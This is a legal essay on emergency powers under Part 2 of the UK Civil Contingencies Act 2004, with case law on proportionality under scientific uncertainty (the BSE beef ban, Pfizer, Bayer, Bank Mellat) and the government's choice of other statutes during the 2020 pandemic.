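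The event or situation may be outside the United Kingdom. Radioactive fallout drifting towards Scotland from a foreign reactor could be an emergency if it threatened serious damage in the UK. But emergency regulations must name the nations or regions in which they apply, all of which are within the UK.

Ministers can change the list of harms by an order that both Houses approve in draft. They may add or remove the disruption of a particular "supply, system, facility or service", but they cannot add a wholly new kind of harm. Baroness Scotland defended the power as a way to keep up with technology, since a society may come to depend on something its lawmakers had never heard of. The Conservative peer Lord Lucas thought that such changes belonged in an Act of Parliament. The power would probably cover a computing service on which hospitals or banks had come to rely.

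### How likely the damage must be

The words "threatens" and "may cause" set no minimum probability. Lord Lucas wanted at least a rough minimum, and proposed replacing "threatens serious damage to" with "seriously threatens" so that a minister would have to consider how likely the damage was as well as how bad it would be. According to Hansard, he worried that anyone can threaten serious damage simply by announcing it, whether or not the threat is credible. Viscount Goschen, another Conservative, raised the case of an asteroid with "a millionth of one per cent" chance of hitting the planet.

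Baroness Scotland refused the change. She said ministers would make a reasonable assessment of both likelihood and consequences, but the potential consequences "and not the level of threat itself" must trigger the powers. She gave the example of a nuclear device, where the likelihood of an explosion might be debatable but the result of doing nothing would be disastrous.

The bill then moved closer to her position. Its clause on war and terrorism already used the words "seriously threatens", and Lord Lucas had wanted to copy them into the rest of the definition. The government instead brought that clause into line with the others. At the final stage, he complained that ministers had made the opposite amendment to the one he sought (Hansard, *Civil Contingencies Bill*). This history makes it hard to argue that an emergency must be probable. A grave danger with a modest chance of happening can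 meet the definition, provided that a reasonable person could take it seriously.

Lord Lucas also objected to the proportionality test. Ministers repeatedly replied that any measures would have to be proportionate, but the bill required them to be proportionate to "an aspect or effect" of the emergency. He argued that by the time anyone applied this test, everyone would be treating the disaster as certain and would ignore its low probability.

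The Act does not tell a minister to discount a measure because the harm is unlikely. This is a real weakness in the drafting, though probably a smaller one than it seems. If the emergency is a situation that *threatens* damage, its uncertainty is one of its aspects, and a minister can be required to weigh it. A court considering Convention rights would also want to know how real the danger was before it accepted a heavy restriction.

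### Who makes the regulations

Under section 20, the monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice by Order in Council, a formal decision of the Privy Council. A senior minister may make them alone if waiting for an Order would cause "serious delay", which the Act defines as a delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. The Prime Minister, any Secretary of State and the commissioners of the Treasury count as senior ministers. In 2004 the government expected the Home Secretary to lead in most cases.

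Whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement specifying the nature of the emergency. The statement must also declare that the maker is satisfied that the conditions in section 21 are met, that the regulations contain only appropriate provisions, that their effect is in due proportion to the part of the emergency they address, and that they are compatible with Convention rights. A minister acting alone must add that an Order in Council would have taken too long.

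The explanatory notes call this statement symbolic, since it partly replaces the royal proclamation that the 1920 Act required. It also has a practical use, because a government that has described the emergency in writing cannot easily change its description when MPs or judges ask why it needed a particular measure.

No one outside government has to agree that an emergency exists before emergency regulations take effect. Lord Phillips of Sudbury, a Liberal Democrat lawyer, proposed that at least four members of a standing panel of Privy Counsellors should confirm it first. The Conservative front bench was sympathetic, but decided that a minister facing something like the attacks of 11 September could not spend time finding them. Another peer suggested using judges instead. Baroness Scotland answered that the courts might later have to review a decision that fellow judges had helped to make.

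### Necessity, urgency and existing law

Section 21 sets three conditions. The first is that "an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The second is that new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency, and the third is that the need for it is urgent. Ministers described the definition of emergency, the necessity and urgency conditions, and the rule of due proportion as a "triple lock". Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat MP, compared the definition to a cheap door lock that a credit card would open, and feared that protection depended entirely on the other two locks.

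Necessity mostly concerns whether ordinary law would be enough. The notes on section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* describe a presumption against emergency regulations where existing legislation is adequate, but the section gives ministers more latitude than "presumption" suggests. They may duplicate an existing power if using it would risk serious delay or if it "might be insufficiently effective", without having to show that it would fail.

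Ministers may also make emergency regulations when they cannot find out in time whether existing law is good enough. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat MP, thought this rewarded laziness, and said in TheyWorkForYou's *Conditions for making emergency regulations* (2004) that the government had far more lawyers than he ever had as a solicitor in a small Scottish town. Mactaggart replied that a useful power might be in an obscure statute that nobody had used in such circumstances, and that ministers might need an outside legal opinion while lives were at risk. The exception protects regulations from challenge if somebody later discovers that an older Act would have been enough.

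Her reply is sensible for the first days of a sudden disaster. It would be much less persuasive for a danger that officials had studied for a year, because they would have had time to check the statute book and ask Parliament to fill any gap.

Urgency depends on how soon somebody has to act and how fast Parliament could pass a bill. Allan pointed out that Britain had answered the September 2001 attacks with an ordinary Act of Parliament. Mactaggart accepted the principle, saying that a great flood might meet the definition of an emergency, but ministers could not use the powers if the normal legislative process would be quick enough.

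### What regulations may do, and where they stop

Once the conditions are met, emergency regulations under section 22 may do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do. They may authorise the taking or destruction of property, with or without compensation, ban travel and public gatherings, allow the armed forces to deploy, and suspend or change other legislation. They may also prohibit "other specified activities", which could cover almost any kind of business. Ministers may use the regulations to give themselves or others the power to issue orders, including spoken ones.

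The permitted purposes of emergency regulations are somewhat wider than the list of harms that can start an emergency. Regulations may protect banks or the work of Parliament, for instance, although according to the notes, disruption to these is not necessarily an emergency in itself. There must first be an emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic.

Under section 23, each provision of emergency regulations must be "appropriate" for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency, and its effect must be "in due proportion" to that aspect or effect. The regulations may not impose military service, ban a strike, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act. Any offence they create must be minor, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison or a fine at the top of the scale for lesser crimes. A large company might find such a penalty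 bearable and have more reason to fear losing its property or receiving an order addressed to it by name.

Under the Act, it must be necessary to make *some* provision about the emergency, but the content of each rule need only be "appropriate". A peer suggested in Hansard that regulations should contain only what was necessary for their purpose, but the final text does not go that far. On its own, the statute is therefore looser than Article 15 of the Convention, which allows only measures that are "strictly required".

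A regulation made under the Act that interferes with a Convention right must satisfy the Convention's proportionality test as well as the Act's requirement of "due proportion". The Act does not divide this requirement into stages, so a court would probably borrow them from human rights cases. Where no Convention right is involved, only the Act's looser requirement applies.

Opposition peers wanted protection for other constitutional laws, such as the Habeas Corpus Act 1816 and the Bill of Rights. Lord Lucas feared that a government might postpone elections indefinitely. Ministers declined to list these laws. According to the notes, the government's legislative drafters advised that regulations could not substantively change laws of constitutional importance, even without a list. That advice is probably right, but no court has tested it.

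### Time limits and Parliament

Emergency regulations expire after 30 days at the latest. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them. If Parliament is in recess for more than a few days, ministers and the Speakers must recall it to meet within five days of the regulations being made.

The seven days run from the day ministers lay the regulations before Parliament, so the regulations can be in force for slightly longer than a week without a vote.

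Either House can stop the regulations by withholding approval. After approval, Parliament can end them early only if both Houses agree. The two Houses can also agree to amend them, a power Parliament rarely has over ministers' regulations. When the regulations expire, the government can make new ones, and the Act does not limit how often it may do so. Each new set must meet the same conditions and be approved by both Houses.

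Ministers must consult the devolved government of any nation the regulations affect, unless the matter is too urgent. A failure to consult does not make the regulations invalid. Ministers must also consider how Parliament and the higher courts can keep working. Baroness Scotland suggested that quarantined MPs might meet by video, and that High Court judges might get priority in an evacuation of London.

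### A failing fuel supply

Suppose a cyberattack disables the computers that schedule fuel deliveries across north-west England. Filling stations have about four days' stock, and the distributor expects repairs to take three weeks.

The scenario meets the definition of an emergency with little difficulty. The Act lists disruption to a fuel supply as a harm, and disruption to health services will follow when nurses and ambulance crews cannot travel. Three weeks of this in a region of more than seven million people would very probably count as serious damage. Mactaggart told the committee that, of all the episodes the government had dealt with, the fuel crisis of 2000 was the most likely to have triggered such powers, chiefly because of the danger to health services. The timing requirement is also clearly met, since the attack has happened and the shortage is developing.

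The necessity condition is harder to meet. The Energy Act 1976 already lets ministers control the supply and use of fuel in an emergency, so they would have to explain why it was not enough. They might want to order a rival distributor to take over the deliveries, while their lawyers need a week to establish whether the Act allows this. With four days' stock left, that doubt would justify emergency regulations. An opponent might answer that Parliament can pass a short bill within days when the parties agree, and the government would then have to show why even that was too slow.

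The regulations could then reserve the remaining fuel for ambulances, requisition tankers and direct the rival firm to make deliveries. They would have to name the North West as the region concerned and provide for a coordinator there. A UK-wide ban on private driving would almost certainly be disproportionate, because Scotland and the south of England still have fuel. The regulations could not prohibit the rival's drivers from striking over the extra work.

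If a minister made the regulations on 1 March and laid them before Parliament on 2 March, they would lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses approved them. With approval, they could last until 30 March. Meanwhile, the owner of a requisitioned tanker could argue in the High Court that the government had idle vehicles of its own, or that it should have paid him.

### Whether a trend can be a "situation"

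The wording is harder to apply when there has been no sudden failure, for example if the region's fuel stocks had fallen a little every month for two years without a cyberattack.

Section 19 covers both an "event" and a "situation". "Situation" is the broader word, and the section does not require a situation to be sudden or new. The explanatory notes give as an example of a possible emergency an epidemic, which in its early weeks may be visible mainly as a rising count of cases. Since a situation qualifies if it "may cause" a listed harm, a minister could argue that two years of falling stocks qualify.

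The notes can also support a narrower reading. Their other examples, a terrorist attack, disruption to fuel supplies and chemical contamination of land, are all definite events. Mactaggart doubted that the powers would cover coastal erosion, which is steady and measurable and destroys homes. She did not say which condition erosion would fail, but the most likely is urgency, because Parliament has decades to legislate for it.

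Ministers gave up the power to declare particular events emergencies. Baroness Scotland had offered the millennium bug as a case where that power might have helped, since everyone knew the date on which computers might fail. She dropped it partly because emergencies "tend to arrive with little warning", but she also said that it was not essential. The second remark suggests that a foreseen danger could still qualify under the general definition, although the first could be read to mean that Parliament did not intend the Act for dangers foreseen long in advance.

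The better view is probably that a trend is evidence of a situation but cannot be the whole of it. A minister has to specify the nature of the emergency in the opening statement, which means identifying what is dangerous about the present. "Stocks are now so low that one cold week would empty them" does this, because it describes a present state of affairs that could cause a listed harm. "Stocks have been falling" describes only the trend, which helps to prove that state of affairs.

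### What must be "about to occur"

The timing of the harm raises a separate problem. Suppose the only refinery able to supply the region will start dismantling its equipment next Monday. Nobody could rebuild it, and serious shortages would begin in about a year.

On one reading, "about to occur" refers to the threatening situation. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that *threatens* serious damage, and section 21 requires that event or situation to have arrived or be about to arrive. The dismantling begins on Monday, so the condition is met even though any fuel shortage is a year away. On the other reading, an emergency is about to occur only when the damage itself is close, and the refinery's closure should be handled through ordinary legislation.

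The text supports the first reading. Section 21 separates an emergency from its "effect" and allows regulations to prevent that effect, which makes sense only if the effect can come later. In committee, opposition MPs tried to insert the word "immediate" before "damage" and other parts of the definition, and the government resisted. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, gave the example of BSE, a cattle disease that people can catch from infected food. The illness might not appear for two years, but officials would immediately have to stop people eating the food. Mactaggart agreed that immediate action might be needed even if the consequences came later, citing a biological agent that caused birth defects nine months later.

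She also told the committee that the bill already implied the idea of an immediate threat, and that without one it was "very difficult to imagine" how the tests of necessity and urgency could be met. This supports the other side. Under the first reading, the words "about to occur" would also exclude very little, because almost any future harm can be redescribed as a present situation that threatens it. Courts tend to read powers to override rights and statutes narrowly, which might lead a judge to insist that the damage be near.

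Mactaggart's two statements are compatible if what must be immediate is the last good chance to act. That would cover contaminated food and the refinery, but exclude a danger that ministers could deal with just as well next year. The explanatory notes do not settle the matter, because they only repeat the statutory words. On balance, the first reading fits the Act better, and the urgency test largely serves the purpose that imminence serves under Article 15. A derogation from the Convention would still have to pass the separate Article 15 test of imminence.

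### Being "satisfied", and how closely a court would look

Earlier versions of the bill let ministers include in the regulations whatever they "thought" appropriate. Opposition MPs wanted "believes on reasonable grounds", as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 7* (2004) shows, and a peer mocked the idea of a minister who only thought he knew his own purpose. On 9 November 2004 the Lords voted by 142 to 127 to delete similar wording from Part 1, according to UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Bill* (2004). On 18 November, the day the bill became law, the government proposed "is satisfied" instead. Hansard records its spokesman saying that whoever made the regulations would have to be "pretty sure" that they were appropriate.

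The word "satisfied" also governs the conditions in section 21, and presumably means the same there. But a minister has to be pretty sure only that a situation threatens serious damage, not that the damage will happen. If a scientist put the chance of a dam failing this week at one in ten, a minister could be entirely satisfied that the dam threatens the town below it. It would be much harder to be satisfied of that if the experts could not agree whether the dam had a fault at all.

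The government refused to add "on reasonable grounds" because it considered the words unnecessary. Courts already expect ministers to act reasonably, and they have long refused to treat "satisfied" as meaning only the minister's private belief. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that judges may check whether the facts behind a minister's judgement exist and whether he took them into account, but weighing those facts is the minister's job. A challenger would therefore do better to show that officials had misread the evidence than to argue that the danger was smaller than they believed.

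Judges would defer less to ministers on the meaning of the Act, which is a question of law. If a minister treated any worrying trend as a "situation", or ignored the closed list, a court could correct the mistake without disputing the facts. Mactaggart accepted that someone affected by the regulations could argue in court that there was no emergency as the Act defines it, or that other powers would have been enough.

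Courts would scrutinise emergency regulations most closely under the Human Rights Act. Section 30 of the 2004 Act classes the regulations as subordinate legislation, even when they change an Act of Parliament, so courts can quash them if they breach Convention rights. A successful challenge could therefore end the measure, which the Belmarsh ruling could not do.

Mactaggart also predicted that judges would be reluctant to replace ministers' discretion with their own, but she was talking about people who might sue to make a government *use* the powers, such as a landowner whose farm had flooded. A court would have more reason to hear a company whose property or business the government had taken over.

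## Proportionality when the science is uncertain: court decisions from 1996 to 2024

A company challenging an emergency order would probably argue that the government had acted on an unproven danger. Judges in Europe have heard this argument many times, mostly in cases without a declared emergency. Beef exporters, makers of antibiotics and insecticides, and an Iranian bank have all made it. Most of them lost, and the judges' reasons show how much doubt about a danger the law allows when a government acts.

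### The ban on British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Vets first detected it in the UK in 1986, and for ten years nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. The advisers had no direct evidence of a link but called exposure to BSE "the most likely explanation". Four days later they said they could not confirm that BSE caused the new variant.

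Between those two statements, the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the data could not prove transmission to humans. It recommended stricter rules on butchery and animal feed. The European Commission went much further on 27 March, when it temporarily banned the UK from exporting cattle, beef and products such as gelatine to the rest of the EU and the rest of the world.

The UK, then a member state, asked the European Court of Justice to annul the ban. It argued that BSE was an old problem, that British controls already assumed people could catch it, and that the remaining risk was negligible. It also suspected the Commission of trying to calm shoppers and rescue the beef market. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the court rejected these arguments. It held that new information about an old disease could justify new measures, and found that the link between the two diseases "had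 ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility".

Nine paragraphs later, the judges described the same link as "probable". They did not explain the change, although the two words imply quite different degrees of danger. Their general rule, which lawyers call the precautionary principle, covers both. When the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, EU institutions may act before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The European Court of Justice gave the same answer in a second beef case, referred by the High Court in London.

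### Proportionality and manifest error

The Commission still had to show that the ban was proportionate. The EU test covers suitability, necessity and balance, and expressly requires an authority with several workable measures to choose the least burdensome. The UK suggested several milder measures, including an EU-wide ban on the riskiest cattle tissues and a ban on eating British cattle more than 30 months old.

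The Commission had wide discretion over agriculture, so the judges would overturn its choice of measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", and they did not try to work out which measure was best. They reviewed its assessment of the evidence in a similar way, looking for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. To win under this standard, a company has to show that the authority made an obvious mistake, and a respectable scientific disagreement will rarely be enough.

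The judges upheld the beef ban on the basis of fairly small doubts. For the meat, they cited a note to the veterinary committee's opinion in which one member pointed out that the evidence on muscle meat came from only nine cattle and could not show that the meat was safe. EU rules already limited British exports of live animals to young calves whose mothers showed no sign of BSE, but the UK had no system for tagging cattle and tracking their movements, so nobody could be certain that a calf was healthy.

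The strongest evidence concerned slaughterhouses. The UK said its own controls were adequate, but inspectors had begun unannounced visits only in May 1995, and a significant proportion of slaughterhouses were breaking the rules. That weakened the argument for a milder measure, because the UK already had one and it was not working properly.

The judges also stressed that the ban was temporary and that research was continuing. The Commission later lifted the ban on exports of bull semen after taking scientific advice. A permanent ban would have been much harder to defend on the evidence of March 1996. The fear later proved justified, as the human disease killed nearly 180 people in the UK, but the Court relied only on what the Commission had known when it acted.

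Review for manifest error became somewhat more demanding in later cases. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice considered the Commission's forecast of how a merger would affect competition. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. The Commission keeps its discretion over complex judgements, but courts can still reject a technical prediction that the evidence does not support.

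### Pfizer and the rule against conjecture

In a 2002 ruling on animal feed, the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, limited authorities' power to act against dangers that science had not excluded. Without a limit, an authority could ban almost anything.

Farmers were adding antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Danish officials worried that livestock bacteria would become resistant to one of these drugs, virginiamycin, and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. A related family of medicines might then stop working. Danish hospitals did not yet use those medicines, and according to the report on which Denmark based its national ban, there was no acute threat to public health.

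The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as evidence that antibiotic resistance could pass from animals to people, but the committee replied that the experiment added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed.

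Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. A judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he reasoned that greater resistance could have very serious consequences for public health. Three years later the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the judges did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real or serious, but held that an authority may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The authority must first obtain a risk assessment, in which independent scientific experts, working transparently, estimate how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. If they have too little data for a full assessment, the authority can act on the best one available.

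Scientists assess the risk, and politicians then decide how much of it society should accept. The Council could therefore depart from its committee's conclusion, provided it gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's opinion. The judges found that the Council had relied heavily on the committee's analysis. They also noted that antibiotic resistance is "virtually irreversible", so waiting for proof could mean losing the medicines for good.

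Segnana approves of this division of work because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate to decide which risks are acceptable. He also thinks the required assessment protects companies from arbitrary bans, but it may protect them less than he suggests. The judges excused the Council for never obtaining a proper scientific opinion on the rat experiment. The manufacturer Alpharma brought the companion case over the antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug's risks, but the judges still upheld the ban, relying on the committee's opinions about other antibiotics and on general reports about resistance.

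### Insecticides and the burden of proof

In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, could threaten the survival of bee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on pesticides, first called for more research. In January 2013 it reported high acute risks to bees from several uses of three neonicotinoids, along with many gaps in the data. The Commission restricted all three that May.

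Two manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued. Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court, as the lower court was now called, dismissed both actions in 2018. Bayer appealed to the European Court of Justice and lost in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

Bayer complained that EFSA had hurried its work. The judges answered that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment when the precautionary principle applies, because the principle exists for cases where the science is unsettled. The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised a reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the legal criteria for approval, but it did not have to wait for further studies. The manufacturer then had to prove that the insecticides did meet the criteria.

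This shift in the burden of proof comes from a licensing law. A pesticide company must show that its product is acceptable before selling it, and a reasonable doubt reopens that question. A company whose product needs no licence has never had to prove the product safe, so a court could not simply apply the same rule to it.

The General Court also considered how far an authority may extend its evidence. EFSA had studied treated seeds and granules, but the Commission had restricted spraying on leaves as well. The Commission argued that sprayed insecticide might travel downwards through a plant. The court found this insufficient because the studies on both sides were weak. The Commission also argued that spray would fall on the soil, where roots could absorb it and carry it through the plant. The court accepted this as a reasonable basis for assuming that spraying posed risks similar to those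 of treated seeds, and upheld the restriction.

*EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (Insurance Journal, 2021) quotes a Bayer spokesperson as saying after the appeal that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. The complaint has some basis, because the judges upheld a ban on amateur use although nobody had established how often amateur gardeners misuse these insecticides. They relied partly on a survey in which a third of people said they read pesticide labels only sometimes or never. The Commission also had to consider the likely costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, but the judges accepted an annex to an internal note as sufficient proof that it had done so.

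The Commission sometimes loses such cases. In 2018, on the same day that it ruled against Bayer and Syngenta, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the restrictions' likely effects. BASF won that case without having to prove that fipronil was safe for bees.

When the evidence about a product's risks is uncertain, the precautionary principle can leave an authority free to restrict the product or to keep it on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) reports that in 2024 the General Court dismissed a case in which the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe argued that the Commission had breached the principle by renewing its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin.

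### Bank Mellat and the four questions

British judges test limits on Convention rights with four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The government lost that case, although it concerned a hidden danger on which ministers could claim expertise.

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered all UK financial firms to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. The Treasury acted under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which allows such orders when nuclear weapons development in another country poses a significant risk to British interests. Ministers said the bank had provided services to organisations connected with Iran's nuclear programme. The order shut the bank out of London's financial market, and the bank argued that this breached its right to property.

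In Lord Reed's version of the test, which later courts often quote, judges first ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, and whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim. They then weigh the harm to the people affected against the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will help to achieve it. The judges in the Belmarsh case had asked much the same questions, but without the final weighing.

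That balance matters when the evidence is uncertain. A government might have good evidence of a terrible danger but little reason to think its order would reduce that danger. The order's benefit then counts for less, while the harm to the company may be immediate and certain.

The Treasury lost by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, in the leading judgment, accepted that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was an exceptionally important aim and justified a precautionary approach. He objected that the Treasury had singled out Bank Mellat. Other Iranian banks could also handle payments for the nuclear programme without realising it, but the Treasury had left them under milder controls and had not adequately explained why. He concluded that the choice was arbitrary and that the harm to Bank Mellat was out of proportion to anything the order could achieve.

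The Supreme Court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before making the order. Lord Reed dissented on both points. He thought that closing London to an important bank could hinder the nuclear programme even if other banks remained open. His view is practical, since governments often have to deal with a danger in stages. After this case, however, they need a good explanation for starting with a particular company.

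### Predictions about security

The courts are more cautious about second-guessing ministers on how dangerous something is. In *R (Lord Carlile) v Home Secretary* (2014), parliamentarians invited Maryam Rajavi, an Iranian dissident living in Paris, to speak at Westminster. The Home Secretary refused to let her into the country, predicting that Iran might respond by harming British people and interests. The parliamentarians said this breached their freedom of expression.

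The Supreme Court upheld the refusal by four votes to one. The majority accepted that judges must decide proportionality for themselves, but saw no basis for replacing the government's forecast of Iranian behaviour with their own, because officials had experience and information that the Court lacked. Lord Kerr dissented because he gave greater weight to free speech in Parliament.

The Supreme Court took a stricter line in 2021, in the case of Shamima Begum, who had travelled to territory held by the Islamic State group as a schoolgirl and later lost her British citizenship. She wanted to return to the UK for her appeal, and the Court of Appeal had decided that the risk was manageable. The Supreme Court unanimously criticised the Court of Appeal for preferring its own view of national security to the Home Secretary's without supporting evidence.

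Under these judgments, a claimant can still challenge a security prediction by showing that ministers got the facts wrong, ignored something important or drew an irrational conclusion. But British judges do not usually demand the kind of independent, published assessment that EU judges expect for a health risk. A UK government would probably face fewer questions about its evidence if it presented a technological danger as a matter of national security rather than product safety.

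### Limiting a company's rights without a derogation

An order against a company would mainly affect its property, which Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention protects for companies as well as people. The article lets states control the use of property in the general interest if the law authorises the control and the state strikes a fair balance between the owner and the public. A state normally has to compensate an owner for taking property away altogether, but often not for restricting its use, even when the restriction is expensive for the owner.

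In March 1996, during the beef crisis, the UK government banned the sale of meat from cattle heads as food. British companies that removed this meat lost their trade and complained to the European Commission of Human Rights that they had received no compensation. In *Pinnacle Meat Processors v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Commission treated the ban as a control on the use of property and rejected the complaint because protecting public health justified the loss.

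By the same reasoning, an order to pause work on an AI model would probably be a control of use, since the company would still own its computers and software. An order to destroy the model or hand it to the state would look more like a taking.

An order not to publish research or release software could also affect freedom of expression under Article 10. States may limit that freedom for reasons including national security, public safety and health, if the limit has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. The Strasbourg court asks whether there is a pressing social need, and generally gives states more latitude to restrict commercial speech than political debate. How far an AI model's output counts as a company's own expression remains unsettled.

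A company must also have access to a fair hearing before an independent court when an order decides its civil rights. A government can sometimes act first and provide the hearing afterwards, but urgency would not justify denying the company any effective way to challenge the order.

None of these limits requires a derogation, so the state does not have to show an imminent threat to the life of the nation. The British government derogated before the Belmarsh detentions because the right to liberty has much narrower exceptions. A government would rarely need to fall back on Article 15 for an order against a company.

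### When a state must act

The claimants so far have argued that a government did too much, but the Convention also lets people complain that it did too little. Under Article 2, which protects life, a state must take reasonable steps against serious dangers that it knows or ought to know about.

Tyrnauz, a town in the Russian Caucasus, lay in the path of frequent mudslides. A dam protected it until a mudslide damaged the dam in 1999. A state institute that monitored mountain hazards repeatedly asked local officials to repair it, or at least to set up observation posts to give people some warning, but the officials did neither. A series of mudslides hit the town in July 2000 and, by the official count, killed eight people.

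In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life. Nobody could have known the date or size of the mudslide, but officials had received specific warnings and had no good explanation for ignoring them. The judges left the choice of precautions to the state and said they would not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. They rejected the residents' claim for lost property, partly because it was unclear whether a repaired dam would have saved the buildings.

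The duty can apply even when victims cannot prove what made them ill. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son lived near a gold-processing plant that used cyanide and where a major spill had occurred. They could not show that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. The Court still ruled against Romania under Article 8, which protects private and family life, because the authorities knew of a serious risk and had not properly assessed it or informed the public. The judges referred to the precautionary principle, although it comes from environmental law and does not appear in the Convention.

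*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) extended the duty to a gradual, global danger. An association of more than 2,000 older women argued that Switzerland's inadequate action on climate change exposed its members to more dangerous heatwaves. The Court found a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. Switzerland had missed its 2020 emissions target and had not set out how much more carbon it could emit. The Court gave states little discretion over whether to pursue adequate climate goals but wide discretion over how to meet them.

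The Swiss case is weak support for a state's duty to act against a worsening trend that experts still dispute. The Court relied on decades of research, reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that governments had endorsed, and commitments that Switzerland had already made. It also said that climate change raised special problems that its earlier environmental cases did not.

### How much evidence is enough

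The EU judges came closest to a usable rule for separating risk from conjecture, although no court in these cases set a percentage. They wanted observations that pointed towards harm, a credible explanation of how it could happen, and an examination of both by somebody competent. In the beef case the observations were ten unusual illnesses. In Pfizer's case they included laboratory evidence that resistance could spread, although no Danish patient had yet lost a treatment.

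The severity and reversibility of the harm also affected how much doubt the judges would tolerate, but they still required evidence. When Parliament debated the 2004 Act, ministers said that the possible consequences should trigger emergency powers, whatever the level of threat. Under *Pfizer*, an EU authority also needs some assessment of how likely those consequences are, so a scenario that nobody has investigated would remain conjecture, however many people it might kill.

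Courts require less evidence to let a government act than to find that it had a duty to act. The Commission could ban British beef when scientists thought a link between BSE and human disease was likely but could not confirm it. Russia broke the law by failing to act after its own experts had repeatedly warned officials about a hazard with a long local history. When the evidence is stronger than conjecture but too weak to create a duty, elected governments choose whether to act, and either choice may be lawful.

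Better evidence of danger does not make a badly chosen measure proportionate. The threat from Iran's nuclear programme was much clearer than the threat from BSE in March 1996, but the Treasury could not explain why it had singled out one bank. The Commission could at least justify targeting the UK by pointing out that 99.7 per cent of confirmed BSE cases had occurred there.

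## The pandemic of 2020 and the unused emergency powers

In the spring of 2020 the British government ordered most people in England to stay at home, closed many businesses and banned most gatherings. It did this without using the 2004 Act or derogating from the Convention. Covid-19 began in the UK with a handful of cases that multiplied, so the episode is the best guide to how ministers and judges treat the two older emergency laws when a danger is at first only a trend.

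### Three statutes to choose from

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China. The UK reported its first cases the next day. For several weeks the government relied on advice to the public, and in mid-March it asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and work from home. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March, and regulations gave it legal force three days later.

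The Health Secretary made those regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had added the relevant powers in 2008 in response to the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that ministers also wanted a new law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, because existing health law did not let them change how public bodies worked. That Act passed through both Houses in three sitting days. It contained no lockdown power for England, but it gave the Scottish and Northern Irish governments powers like those in the 1984 Act.

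Ministers did not use the emergency powers in Part 2 of the 2004 Act during the pandemic, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirms that no government ever has. The review explains that governments usually prefer laws written for one kind of crisis, such as a failure of energy or water supplies, because Parliament has already examined them and the people who apply them know how they work. By contrast, governments used the 1920 Act 12 times, the last in 1974, according to the Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute in Cambridge.

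### The government's reasons

On 19 March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the 2004 Act would not have worked because the problem was "known about early enough for it not to qualify as an ..." (quoted by UK Police Law Blog). He reasoned that if there was time to pass a bill, the government must have known about the problem for too long to use the Act. The following month Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told a Commons committee that Part 2 was for an "unexpected bolt from the blue" and that the pandemic had been a developing threat.

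Gove's reading is hard to accept, since the Act does not require an emergency to be a surprise and its explanatory notes mention epidemics, which always develop over time. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, thought his explanation was consistent with neither the Act nor the official guidance on it. Her evidence appears in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021), the fullest parliamentary account of the decision not to use the Act.

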